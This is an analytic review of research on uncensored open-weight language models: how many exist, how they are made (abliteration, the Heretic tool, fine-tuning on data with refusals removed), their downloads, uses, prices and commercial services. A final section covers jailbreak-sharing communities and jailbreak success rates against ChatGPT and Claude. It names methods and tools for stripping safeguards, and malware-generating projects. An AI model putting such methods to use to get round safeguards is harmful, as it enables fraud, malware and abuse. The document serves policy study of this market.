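Sokhansanj (2025) ran the simplest search, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. He searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for 18 terms, including "uncensored", "jailbreak", "unlock" and "roleplay". He then dropped image generators, speech systems and other models that don't write text. By 9 September 2025 he had 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files) from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million downloads.

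Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, also looked for unrestricted models whose descriptions don't mention refusals. They gathered 17,104 candidates by 1 July 2025 and mapped which models and datasets each one came from. A model fine-tuned on a dataset full of harmful answers, for example, is probably unrestricted whatever its description says. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,436 labeled models and used it to classify the rest. It identified 11,598 models as unrestricted, averaging 15,461 downloads each.

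10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) has the most recent count. The company searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything published by 15 prolific accounts, which yielded 17,727 candidates dated between January 2024 and early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 3,471 of them as original unrestricted models, 8,164 as repackaged copies, 547 as merges (blends of several models) and 178 as harmful datasets, and rejected the other 30%.

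A repackaged copy is usually the same model with its parameters stored less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search method | 18 terms | Search terms, then a classifier that uses links between models | 55 terms and 15 known accounts, then GPT-5 |
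| Period | Up to 9 September 2025 | Up to 1 July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Total | 8,608 repositories | 11,598 models | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies |
| Downloads | 43.1 million | 15,461 on average | No total |
| Main weakness | Terms that also match ordinary models | Includes models that nobody modified | No human check of GPT-5's sorting |

All three totals include many copies. Lin and colleagues classed 8,647 of their models as compressed versions of others, which leaves 2,951, fairly close to 10a Labs' 3,471 originals and 547 merges. The two counts cover periods that only partly overlap, so some of the agreement is luck. Still, there were probably a few thousand distinct unrestricted models by early 2026, and the rest were the same models in other formats.

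Sokhansanj's search terms probably caught many models that don't belong in his count. A role-play model may never have had its refusals removed, and "unlock" could match a line of advertising. When Lin and colleagues tried keyword matching on their own labeled models, it sorted only 74% correctly, against 99% for their classifier. About 30% of 10a Labs' candidates were false matches, and if the same were true of Sokhansanj's, his total would fall to about 6,000. He kept separate results for each term, so anyone can check how many models came from "roleplay" alone. Keyword searches also miss models whose makers use none of the terms, which lowers the count.

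10a Labs' figures depend on a single pass by GPT-5. Nobody compared its decisions with a person's, so the error rate is unknown.

### Where 179 million downloads came from

Multiplying 11,598 models by 15,461 downloads each gives about 179 million, more than four times Sokhansanj's total, even though Lin and colleagues collected their data ten weeks earlier. Missing data explain little of the difference. Hugging Face gave no download figure for 837 of Sokhansanj's repositories, but if those were as popular as his others, they would add fewer than 5 million.

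The ten most downloaded models listed by Lin and colleagues account for 85 million of the 179 million downloads, or nearly half. Seven of the ten are ordinary models that nobody had removed safeguards from. Three of these are releases from the French company Mistral, and four are older base models, three called GPT-Neo and one called GPT-J. Together, the seven have 72.6 million downloads.

Lin and colleagues count base models because they define an uncensored model as one without proper filtering or ethical safeguards, whether or not anybody removed them. The definition makes sense for studying crime, since criminals have built services on the base model GPT-J, but a download of Mistral's base model is not evidence that somebody was trying to avoid refusals. Many people who download base models are developers who want a model to train further.

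The dates have the same problem. Lin and colleagues report that the first 36 uncensored models, including GPT-J, appeared on 2 March 2022. But Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) explain in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* that Hugging Face began recording creation dates on that day and assigned that date to every older model.

Sokhansanj's total of 43.1 million downloads can't include all of these models. The three from Mistral have 42.5 million, and mradermacher, the most active account in his data, has another 9.2 million.

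Without the seven ordinary models, the total is still about 107 million downloads. But Lin and colleagues found 25 models with more than a million downloads each, and without those 25 their total falls to between 56 and 79 million. The total is a range because each of the 15 models outside the top ten could have anywhere from 1 million to 2.6 million downloads. The remaining models then average roughly 4,800 to 6,800 downloads, against about 5,500 for Sokhansanj's repositories with known figures. The two studies are less alike than these averages suggest, because Sokhansanj's average still includes the most popular models in his sample. Even so, the disagreement seems to come mainly from a couple of dozen very popular models.

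The seven ordinary models make up 0.06% of Lin and colleagues' list but 40% of its downloads, so a classifier can be right about 99% of models and still give a misleading download total. The average number of downloads is also typical of very few models, since only 8% had more than 10,000.

### Downloads and users

Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, including requests that only ask about a file without fetching it. Someone who copies a whole repository of compressed versions can add several downloads at once. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* confirms that the figures are not adjusted for repeat downloads by the same user. Publishers with an eligible business plan can buy more detailed logs, but outside researchers have only the public totals.

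If a developer's automated tests start a fresh rented computer 20 times a day and download the model each time, they add 7,300 downloads a year, more than the average for a repository in Sokhansanj's data. All-time totals can also fall, as users report in the Hugging Face forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, where one reply suggests treating the drops as corrections.

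Download counts can also understate use. Someone can get a model from another site, or copy it from a friend, without appearing in Hugging Face's figures. A company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers, though Sokhansanj thinks this is rare for unrestricted models. He found one unrestricted model among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large service that sells access to models from many developers.

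Comparisons within Hugging Face are more informative than the raw totals because the same counting rules apply to both sides. The site had more than 2 million models when Sokhansanj finished collecting, so his 8,608 repositories were about 0.4% of the total. Their share of chat models must be higher, since the 2 million include image generators and many other kinds of software. But all his repositories together had only 12% more downloads than a single ordinary chat model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had 38.4 million at the time.

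People often download modified models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads on the site to fine-tuned models and another 16% to models given further pretraining. People make these changes to adapt a model to a language, a subject or a job, and removing refusals is a small part of that activity.

The comparison with Qwen may make demand for unrestricted models look smaller than it is. Companies' automated systems download ordinary models repeatedly, while hobbyists who keep one unrestricted model on a home computer do not. Unrestricted models could therefore have more users per download than ordinary ones. Neither study shows how many users there are, and 43 million downloads could come from a few hundred thousand people or many millions.

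### Whether the labels are accurate

An account can label a model "uncensored" without having changed it much, so Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 requests. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the answers, counting partial ones as compliance. Sokhansanj graded 300 of the answers himself, and his grades matched GPT-5's on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of cases.

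One of the five unmodified models, a small DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the requests. The other four averaged about 14%, so the headline figures may understate the usual effect of modification.

Some of the test's requests ask for help with fraud or making drugs, but nearly half concern things that Chinese rules restrict, such as a poem praising Tibetan independence. Few people outside China would call a model more dangerous for writing that poem. The test is therefore good evidence that the modified models refuse less, but weaker evidence about how harmful they are.

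It also can't validate the full list of 8,608. Eighteen of the 20 modified models have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, so the result supports those two labels but doesn't show what "roleplay" models do. Lin and colleagues tested 84 models they had classed as uncensored and found a compliance rate of 69%, compared with 23% for 22 models classed as censored. They measured compliance by searching for phrases typical of a refusal, which is a crude method, but two AI graders also scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The uncensored models averaged above 4 and the censored ones below 2.

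A typical unrestricted model is small. Sokhansanj found that the number of models peaks at about 8 billion parameters, and 41% of 10a Labs' entries have between 3 and 8 billion. Models of this size run on home computers, but they are far less capable than the best closed models. Most of the supply therefore suits users who lose little by switching to a weak model, such as the interactive fiction hobbyist in the earlier example.

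Makers' descriptions of their models also advertise sexual uses far more often than hacking. Lin and colleagues sorted the models in their study by advertised use and found 5,056 for uncensored content in general, 3,446 for sexual role-play, 2,369 for sexual storytelling and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. A model can appear in several groups, and the search terms included "NSFW" and "lewd", which inflates the sexual categories. Even so, the role-play and hacking categories would be close in size only if the count had missed most of the hacking models.

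### Makers, copiers and takedowns

10a Labs distinguishes makers, who remove a model's refusals, from repackagers, who publish compressed copies of the result. It found at least 1,055 makers and 1,011 repackagers, and only 24% of the makers also repackage. Among the makers, 61% published a single model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the original modified models.

Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. The largest, mradermacher, published 2,905 copies, or 36% of the total. It takes requests from the public and has about 3,000 discussions on its request page. The owner of the third-largest account describes himself as part of mradermacher's team, so the three accounts may represent only two separate groups.

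Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but the number varies widely. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 models, or more than nine per model. Without that maker, the average falls to about 1.9.

Sokhansanj found similar concentration in downloads, with five accounts receiving 60.6% and 20 accounts receiving 85.8%. His abstract mistakenly gives 60.6% as the share of "the top 5%" of accounts, which would be about 65 accounts, but the top 20 alone received more than that. He also estimates that compressed copies make up nearly half of the repositories but only 10% of downloads. That is hard to reconcile with the 21.5% of downloads that went to mradermacher, an account that mostly publishes compressed copies. He inferred the formats from labels without checking the files, so this breakdown is probably unreliable.

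Copying makes takedowns ineffective against any particular model. If Hugging Face deletes an original, working compressed versions remain under other accounts. Triangle104, the second-largest repackager with 936 copies, disappeared from the site after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs reports that copies of those models still circulate, though it doesn't count them. Lin and colleagues also found 3,826 of the models they studied, or 33%, on at least one of five other platforms, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope.

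10a Labs suggests that the repackagers are the bottleneck in the supply, since action against a few accounts would affect more models than action against hundreds of makers. That is true of existing copies, but the effect may not last, because making a compressed copy requires little skill and Hugging Face itself offers a free tool for it. Sokhansanj notes that TheBloke, who made many of the most popular compressed models, has become less active. Other accounts kept publishing copies, so the work may be concentrated in a few accounts more because that is convenient than because few people can do it.

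### What automation changed

Abliterating a model used to require some knowledge of its internal workings. Heretic, a free program by the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, automated the process in late 2025. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5% of that month's originals. Makers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

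Heretic probably caused most of this rise, but perhaps not all of it. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after its release, about 183 of the 338 models a month came from Heretic and 155 from other methods. Those 155 alone are well above the earlier average of 89, though some may be unlabeled Heretic models, because 21% of all originals have no indication of how they were made. The earlier average also covers nearly two years of growth, so the rate just before Heretic's release was probably higher than 89. But Sokhansanj saw growth slowing in mid-2025 and attributed the slowdown to a shortage of notable new models to modify, so a surge a few months later without Heretic would be surprising.

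The number of makers rose from about 640 to more than 1,055. Heretic's users made an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned on data without refusals. Slightly under half of Heretic's users stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75% of people who used fine-tuning.

Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models by the end of May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Huo Jingnan's NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). That count presumably includes repackaged copies, so it isn't comparable with 10a Labs' count of 3,471 original models, which covers every method of removing safeguards. NPR also cites the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research consortium in Nebraska, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those made by other methods. Lin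 and colleagues found the opposite for mid-2025, with 548 abliterated models and 1,620 made by training or fine-tuning.

Makers of unrestricted models build on whatever models are available. The share of new unrestricted models based on Chinese releases rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then settled at about half. 10a Labs attributes this to the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models and sees no particular preference for Chinese models.

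This growth in supply doesn't prove that demand grew. When a model takes a few minutes to make, someone will publish it even if hardly anybody wants it. Removing safeguards also took little effort per user even before Heretic. Automation gives users more models to choose from, and sooner after each release, but someone who was content with last year's unrestricted model gains little.

### Software built on unrestricted models

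Applications are better evidence of use than uploads, because a developer has to choose a model and write software around it. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, and found 1,643 projects that use an unrestricted model, recommend one or select one by default.

General chatbots make up 37% of the GitHub projects, cybersecurity tools 16% and programs for processing documents another 16%. Sexual role-play or storytelling accounts for 92 projects, under 6%, a much smaller share than in the descriptions of the models. People who want role-play may use an existing chat program rather than write one, so counting GitHub projects probably underestimates that demand.

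10a Labs classed 411 projects (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous. The report has no category for harmless projects, so even a document summarizer counts as ambiguous if it uses an unrestricted model. No one checked GPT-5's output here either.

Lin and colleagues reached a very different figure. They found 229 such projects on GitHub, which two security professionals reviewed by hand. Only 14 (6%) were malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, which the researchers count as malicious, and none was for hacking. 10a Labs searched later and more widely, using 37 terms for kinds of application as well as model names, so it may have found malicious projects that a search by model name would miss. Terms aimed at misuse would also raise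 the malicious share. The true proportion could be well below 25%, and it wouldn't show how much harm the projects do, because they vary so much in popularity. The 1,643 projects have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) in total, an average of seven each.

The timing of these projects is more revealing than their number. New ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, several months before Heretic, at about the time that Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models on a home computer, became well established. 43% of the projects mention Ollama in their instructions, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. A single family of unrestricted models, Dolphin, powers 30% of the projects, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its place in Ollama's catalog. (The company Venice.ai commissioned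 one of the Dolphin models for its own paid service.)

10a Labs concludes that the number of applications follows ease of installation more closely than it follows the supply of modified models. This fits the earlier inequality, where the cost of running a model matters much more to a typical user than the cost of removing its safeguards. But the conclusion rests only on timing. Software built on ordinary models may have grown just as fast in those months, and without that comparison it's impossible to say how much of the rise is related to refusals.

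Lin and colleagues also identified 52 commercial websites that ran on unrestricted open-weight models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Most of the 52 sites (71%) also offered models with safeguards or closed models such as GPT-4o, so the operators evidently expect customers to want both restricted and unrestricted models.

### What the makers keep

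Makers of modified models can start from a base model or from one its developer has already trained as an assistant, so the counts also give some evidence of whether people who don't want refusals still want the rest of the assistant training.

Abliteration only makes sense on a model that refuses requests, which means one that has had safety training and nearly always assistant training too. The share of abliterated models is therefore a minimum for the share that began as assistants. Heretic alone accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. Applying that share to the about 1,500 originals published after Heretic's release gives roughly 820 models, or 24% of the 3,471 originals published since January 2024. Another 17% are abliterated models whose makers don't name a tool. At least 40% of the originals, then, probably began as assistants. The real figure is likely to be much higher,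 because this minimum leaves out fine-tuned assistants and models with no stated method.

Lin and colleagues' tests suggest that fine-tuners, too, start from assistants. They sampled 12 models made by training or fine-tuning and 12 made by abliteration, then tested the models these came from, which complied with only 21% and 13% of harmful requests, respectively. Base models seldom produce stock refusals, so most of these starting models had already learned to refuse. Eight of Sokhansanj's 20 modified models also have "Instruct" in their names, the usual label for an assistant-trained model, and others come from assistants without that label, including the DeepSeek model he tested in its original form.

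Makers who fine-tune models often deliberately preserve the assistant training. Some take a dataset of ordinary questions and helpful answers and delete the refusals with scripts that search for phrases such as "As an AI language model, I cannot". Lin and colleagues traced 183 models to data of this kind. The makers of another 454 wanted more than the absence of refusals and used datasets that contain harmful material.

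Most people who modify these models seem to want to remove the refusals but keep the assistant. The counts don't measure how many users reject assistant training altogether, because those users can download a base model as it is. Their downloads would be hidden among the millions by developers who want a base model to build on.

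## Usage records and prices

Download counts don't show what people do with a model. Companies that host models can see this for their own customers, because every request passes through their computers, and some have published breakdowns by subject. Role-play accounts for about half of what OpenRouter's customers do with open-weight models, but for only one ChatGPT message in 250. Both figures can be right, because the two services have different users and the studies measure different things.

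### Role-play on OpenRouter

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They had no access to the text itself, but OpenRouter used a Google program to label the subjects of about 0.25% of prompts and answers. This sample came only from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The program reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, and consistent labels go back only to May 2025.

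Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled, and programming made up another 15 to 20%. The role-play category includes role-playing games, adult content and creative dialogue. Across open-weight and closed models together, the program labeled nearly 60% of role-play tokens as role-playing games and 15.4% as adult.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of OpenRouter's traffic is sexual. Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025, and 52% of those tokens were role-play, or about 17% of all traffic. Closed models handled 42% of role-play and open-weight models the other 58%, so role-play as a whole was about 30% of traffic. Adult content was 15.4% of role-play, or just under 5% of all traffic. The inputs cover slightly different weeks and leave out requests that fit no category. The adult label probably misses some sexual content,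 because it relies on the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, which in role-play may only describe the fictional characters.

An adult label doesn't mean that an ordinary model would have refused the request, and most of this traffic seems to go to ordinary models. Sokhansanj found only one unrestricted model there in October 2025, which doesn't show how much it was used. However, none of the ten open-weight developers with the most traffic specializes in unrestricted models. The tenth, Google, handled 0.82 trillion tokens in 13 months, so any specialist handled less than that. DeepSeek handled 14.37 trillion.

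Closed models' share of the role-play market nevertheless fell during 2025, from about 70% in May to 42% in the last weeks of the study, while the share of open-weight models from outside China rose from 22% to 43%. Leike had predicted this kind of loss. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players like open models partly because they have fewer content filters, but they didn't test that explanation against price, which could account for much of the shift.

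Role-play uses many tokens because a chat program usually sends the whole conversation back to the model with every new message. If each exchange adds 300 tokens, a conversation of 20 exchanges uses 300 × (1 + 2 + ... + 20), or 63,000 tokens. A hobbyist who has two such conversations a day uses about 46 million tokens a year. At the average prices OpenRouter's customers paid, those tokens would cost $89 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and $18 with DeepSeek V3. The $71 saving is more than the $60 a year that blocked requests were worth to the hobbyist in the earlier example.

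Across all the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. That comparison mixes strong models with weak ones, so it doesn't rule out price as a reason for choosing a model, and Aubakirova and colleagues describe hobbyists as very sensitive to cost. DeepSeek's models, which people use mainly for role-play and casual chat, are cheap. They may also refuse less than most, judging by the one small DeepSeek model that Sokhansanj tested in its original form. We can't tell from the usage records how much of their use is due to price and how much to any lower rate of refusal.

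### ChatGPT

ChatGPT is much larger than OpenRouter, and its users can't choose another company's model when it refuses. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations, conducted with the Harvard economist David Deming when the service had 700 million weekly users. AI classifiers sorted the messages by subject. Only 0.4% concerned games and role-play, a category that includes treating the chatbot as a girlfriend, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. Another 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*.

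At 2.5 billion messages a day, the 0.4% of ChatGPT messages classed as games and role-play comes to 10 million. OpenRouter handled 100 trillion tokens over 13 months, or about 250 billion a day. If 30% of those were role-play and each request used 5,400 tokens, the average across all subjects in late 2025, OpenRouter handled about 14 million role-play requests a day. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, and ChatGPT's figure includes games with no role-play. Even so, the two services may have handled similar amounts of role-play, even though it made up a much larger share of OpenRouter's use.

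OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular series. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on October 26, covers messages from individual accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. Rijo (2026) went through the 24 spreadsheets behind it in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. The spreadsheets draw on a million messages a month from adults. By September 2026, practical guidance made up 28.1% of messages and writing 21.4%.

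The new series can't be used to update the 0.4% figure because OpenAI publishes only seven broader topics, although its classifier still has a separate label for games and role-play. According to OpenAI's notes on the data, role-play counts as "self-expression", together with greetings and personal reflection, while fiction counts as "writing", together with edited emails and translations. None of the topics covers refusals, so the series doesn't show how often people asked for something that ChatGPT wouldn't do.

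Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* uses data that OpenAI didn't select. A U.S. panel shared its ChatGPT conversations with the university's researchers, who analyzed 3.4 million of them from 65,689 adults between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the largest of 28 subjects at 10.2%, so any sexual subject on the list had at most that share.

The Rutgers figures also depend on the counting method. Health's share of conversations rose from 10.2% to 22% when the researchers looked for it in every conversation instead of giving each conversation one main subject. Studies that give each message a single label could undercount sexual content in the same way. For example, a request for help editing an erotic story might be counted only as editing.

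### People missing from the records

A restricted service loses the users who most dislike its restrictions, so its usage records understate demand. Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 users mainly want sexual fiction, and 80 of them leave because the service refuses to write it. The other 20 are 2.2% of the 920 remaining users, down from 10%. They may also stop asking once they learn what the service refuses, which would lower the recorded share further.

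OpenAI's sample also leaves out people who deleted their accounts and people who didn't allow OpenAI to train on their conversations, Rijo reports. People who write erotica or ask about illegal drugs have more reason than most to opt out, so the sample may undercount them. The Rutgers panel may undercount them too, since everyone in it was willing to let researchers read their conversations.

OpenRouter's records are probably biased in the other direction. People who are content with ChatGPT have little reason to open an account there, so its customers are mostly developers and enthusiasts who care which model they use. Its subject labels also leave out customers who paid full price to keep their prompts private, who may well make more sensitive requests than the rest.

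Public collections of chats have their own biases. *WildChat*, published in 2024, collected a million conversations by giving people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for anonymous logs. Free, anonymous access may attract people who wouldn't make the same requests from their own accounts, while public logs put off people with confidential questions.

Most unrestricted models are small enough to run at home, where their use leaves no record with any of these companies. On OpenRouter, models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share among open-weight models, but Aubakirova and colleagues warn that total use of small models may still have grown, since people often host them themselves. The share of AI use that involves an unrestricted model is therefore unknown, and it can't be found by averaging the ChatGPT and OpenRouter figures.

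### What customers pay

If demand for unrestricted models were strong and few companies sold them, those companies could charge more for them than for ordinary models. Venice.ai is the most developed commercial service that 10a Labs found. It sells access to 144 text, image, video and audio models, including closed ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Dolphin model it commissioned is a modified version of Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters, and reportedly refuses 2.2% of requests in a test.

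Venice sells one unrestricted text model for general use and another for role-play. The table compares the prices 10a Labs listed for them with what OpenRouter's customers paid for ordinary models in 2025.

| Model | Type | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Venice Uncensored 1.1 | Unrestricted | 0.20 (input only) |
| Venice Role Play Uncensored | Unrestricted | 0.50 (input only) |
| Qwen 2 7B | Ordinary, open-weight | 0.05 |
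| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ordinary, closed | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Ordinary, open-weight | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ordinary, closed | 1.94 |

Venice's prices cover only input, the text a customer sends, while the OpenRouter figures average input and output. Output usually costs more, but the average request on OpenRouter had only about 400 tokens of output, compared with 6,000 of input. If Venice charges four times as much for output as for input, its average price on such requests would be $0.24 for the general model ((6,000 × 0.20 + 400 × 0.80) / 6,400) and $0.59 for the role-play model.

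On that assumption, the general model costs more than Gemini 2.0 Flash and less than DeepSeek V3. Both are probably more capable than a small unrestricted model, so Venice's customers may be paying a little more than they would for a restricted model of similar quality. Comparing the prices of the same model with and without its safeguards, from the same host, would give a firmer answer. The role-play model costs two and a half times as much as the general one, but both are unrestricted, so the difference must come from something else, such as a larger model or better writing.

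The hobbyist with 46 million tokens a year would pay about $27 for Venice's role-play model, $9 more than for DeepSeek V3. Someone who constantly ran into refusals would find that cheap. A low price is weak evidence of low demand, because competition can keep prices near cost even when customers value a product highly. Venice faces unusually direct competition, since other people have published 73 repackaged copies of the model it commissioned, all free to download. It can charge for running the model and for convenience, but it can charge little for the lack of refusals.

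Abliteration.ai sells mainly to businesses. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, reports that the company was incorporated in March 2026 and launched in September, with plans from $20 a month. The headline is slightly misleading, because customers rent models that the company has already modified, including a version of GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI also charged $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus at its 2023 launch, so again there is no obvious premium for an unrestricted model, although the two subscriptions may allow very different amounts of use.

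Abliteration.ai also sells a way to restrict what a model does. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers a system in which customers write their own rules and software allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates each request. In the company's examples, the software allows security research but refuses to help someone harass a coworker. Customers for this product are dissatisfied with a developer's safeguards, but they want to choose the restrictions themselves rather than use a model that will do anything for anyone.

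Neither company's prices reveal how many people pay them. A $20 subscription could have a hundred customers or a million.

### What people want unrestricted models for

Sexual content and fiction are the best-measured uses because both have labels in the OpenRouter data. But the labels don't separate requests that an ordinary model would refuse from the many it would answer. For example, an ordinary model can write a fantasy adventure unless the story becomes too violent or sexual.

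Online discussions are a poor substitute for usage records, because people post about what interests or annoys them. *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, by a co-author of the 2025 ChatGPT study, disputes a *Harvard Business Review* article that used Reddit and Quora posts to rank "therapy and companionship" as the top use of generative AI. In ChatGPT's own records, the nearest category was relationships and personal reflection, at 1.9%.

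Forum posts can also understate sexual use. *Me and My Bot* (2026) examines Reddit communities for AI companions and finds that sexual role-play was the main topic of less than 8% of posts about relationships with chatbots. Companionship and romance were each the main topic of about six times as many posts. The figure for sexual role-play may be low because each post could have only one main topic and some of the communities ban explicit material. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of chatbot role-play, finds that users complained of too little sexual content far more often than too much. Some traded advice on getting past the filters of Character.AI, a popular role-play service. The complaints and advice are good evidence of demand for sexual content, but they don't show what share of users want it.

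Demand for privacy is harder to measure because it often accompanies demand for fewer limits. Abliteration.ai, for example, promises not to retain customers' data by default. A person who runs an unrestricted model at home may care mainly about keeping conversations private, and might be just as happy with an ordinary model on the same computer. Customers who decline OpenRouter's discount for sharing data pay more for privacy, but Aubakirova and colleagues don't report how many do.

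The evidence that people use unrestricted models for security work comes mostly from software projects and sellers' advertising. Cybersecurity tools are a sizable minority of the GitHub projects built on these models. Abliteration.ai advertises to "red teams", people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and to companies that need examples of abusive messages to train their own filters. Advertising only shows which customers a company hopes to attract, so the amount of paid security work done with these models is unknown.

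Some users object only to one government's censorship. In 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Perplexity had a commercial reason to do this, because a search product that avoids such questions is less useful. Demand for answers on these subjects is probably a small share of all use in the United States. In the Rutgers University panel, 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law, and 43% of those concerned society at large rather than the person's own affairs. Presumably few of the resulting 3.4% of conversations involved subjects that Chinese rules restrict. The share could be much higher among people who live under those rules, but the panel included only Americans.

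Crime attracts the most attention, but the evidence on it is poor. *Malla* (2024), the first systematic study of the criminal market, examined 212 malicious services and projects built on language models. Some ran on unrestricted open-weight models, while others passed customers' requests to ordinary commercial models with a jailbreak attached. Criminals who can buy the second kind don't need an unrestricted model. The study dates from an early stage of the market, when open-weight models were much weaker than they are now.

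The more recent GitHub search by 10a Labs found nine programs made specifically to generate malware. One GitHub user maintains a hacking assistant with 201 stars and a malware generator with 25, both of which run on an older Dolphin model. At least one project built on Venice's service or its Dolphin model imitates WormGPT, a criminal chatbot from 2023. The makers of these tools added their own prompts and software to existing models without modifying the models further.

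Nine malware generators is a small number, but criminals have good reason not to publish their tools on GitHub, and one effective tool could do more damage than hundreds of unused ones. Harm therefore can't be inferred from the share of use. Suppose sexual role-play accounts for nearly all use of unrestricted models and crime for a fraction of a percent. Role-players would then provide nearly all the commercial pressure on developers, but crime could still account for most of the harm.

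## Jailbreak communities and the people who make unrestricted models

Usage records cover what people ask for, but they can't show why someone tries to get past a refusal. Researchers have mostly studied this through jailbreaks, because people have shared them publicly since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Far fewer people make unrestricted models, but two of the best-known makers have explained why they do.

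### People who share jailbreaks

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites. They counted 1,405 of the prompts (9%) as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed on which were jailbreaks.

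The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 632 of those (79%) posted only one. Another 28 accounts posted over more than 100 days, with about nine prompts each. The paper's 131 "jailbreak communities" are clusters of similarly worded prompts grouped by an algorithm, not groups of people. A typical small cluster came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones averaged 24 accounts and 208 days.

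Far more people read these prompts than wrote them. Reddit's r/ChatGPTJailbreak had 13,500 members at the time of the study, and Shen and colleagues found jailbreaks from only 183 accounts there. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that the forum had more than 229,000 members when Reddit banned it in December 2025. Membership had grown seventeenfold in about two years, but ChatGPT was also growing fast, and 229,000 is about 0.03% of the 700 million people who used it each week in 2025.

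### Patches and permanent copies

A jailbreak for a closed model works only until the developer blocks it. Shen and colleagues measured this by trying 55 prompts from the larger clusters on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, and counted a success only if the model answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
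|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The figures in the first column are high because the questions covered subjects such as legal advice and political campaigning, which GPT-3.5 usually answered without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks made much more difference to questions about illegal activity, where they raised the March version's success rate from 5% to 52%.

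The June update hardly affected the prompts, but most of them failed in November. Someone who used an average jailbreak on the November version was only a quarter as likely to get an answer as someone who simply asked. That version refused to add 1 and 1 when a jailbreak came with the question, so OpenAI had apparently trained it to recognize the prompts. But altered versions of the best prompt still succeeded up to 86% of the time. Shen and colleagues also report that one of the most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days, though this doesn't show that it worked for all of that time.

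More recent jailbreaks seem to succeed much less often. *PrompTrend* (2025) traces 43% of the jailbreaks in its data to Discord, where they appeared before reaching other sites. Prompts from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from GitHub 1.3%. Discord prompts worked more often against Anthropic's Claude models (3.9%) than against OpenAI's models (1.6%). Shen and colleagues used different tests, so the exact decline in success is unknown. A user who tries many prompts has a better chance than 2.8%. If 30 prompts each had an independent 2.8% chance, at least one would work 57% of the time (1 − 0.972³⁰), but the real figure is lower because similar prompts tend to fail together.

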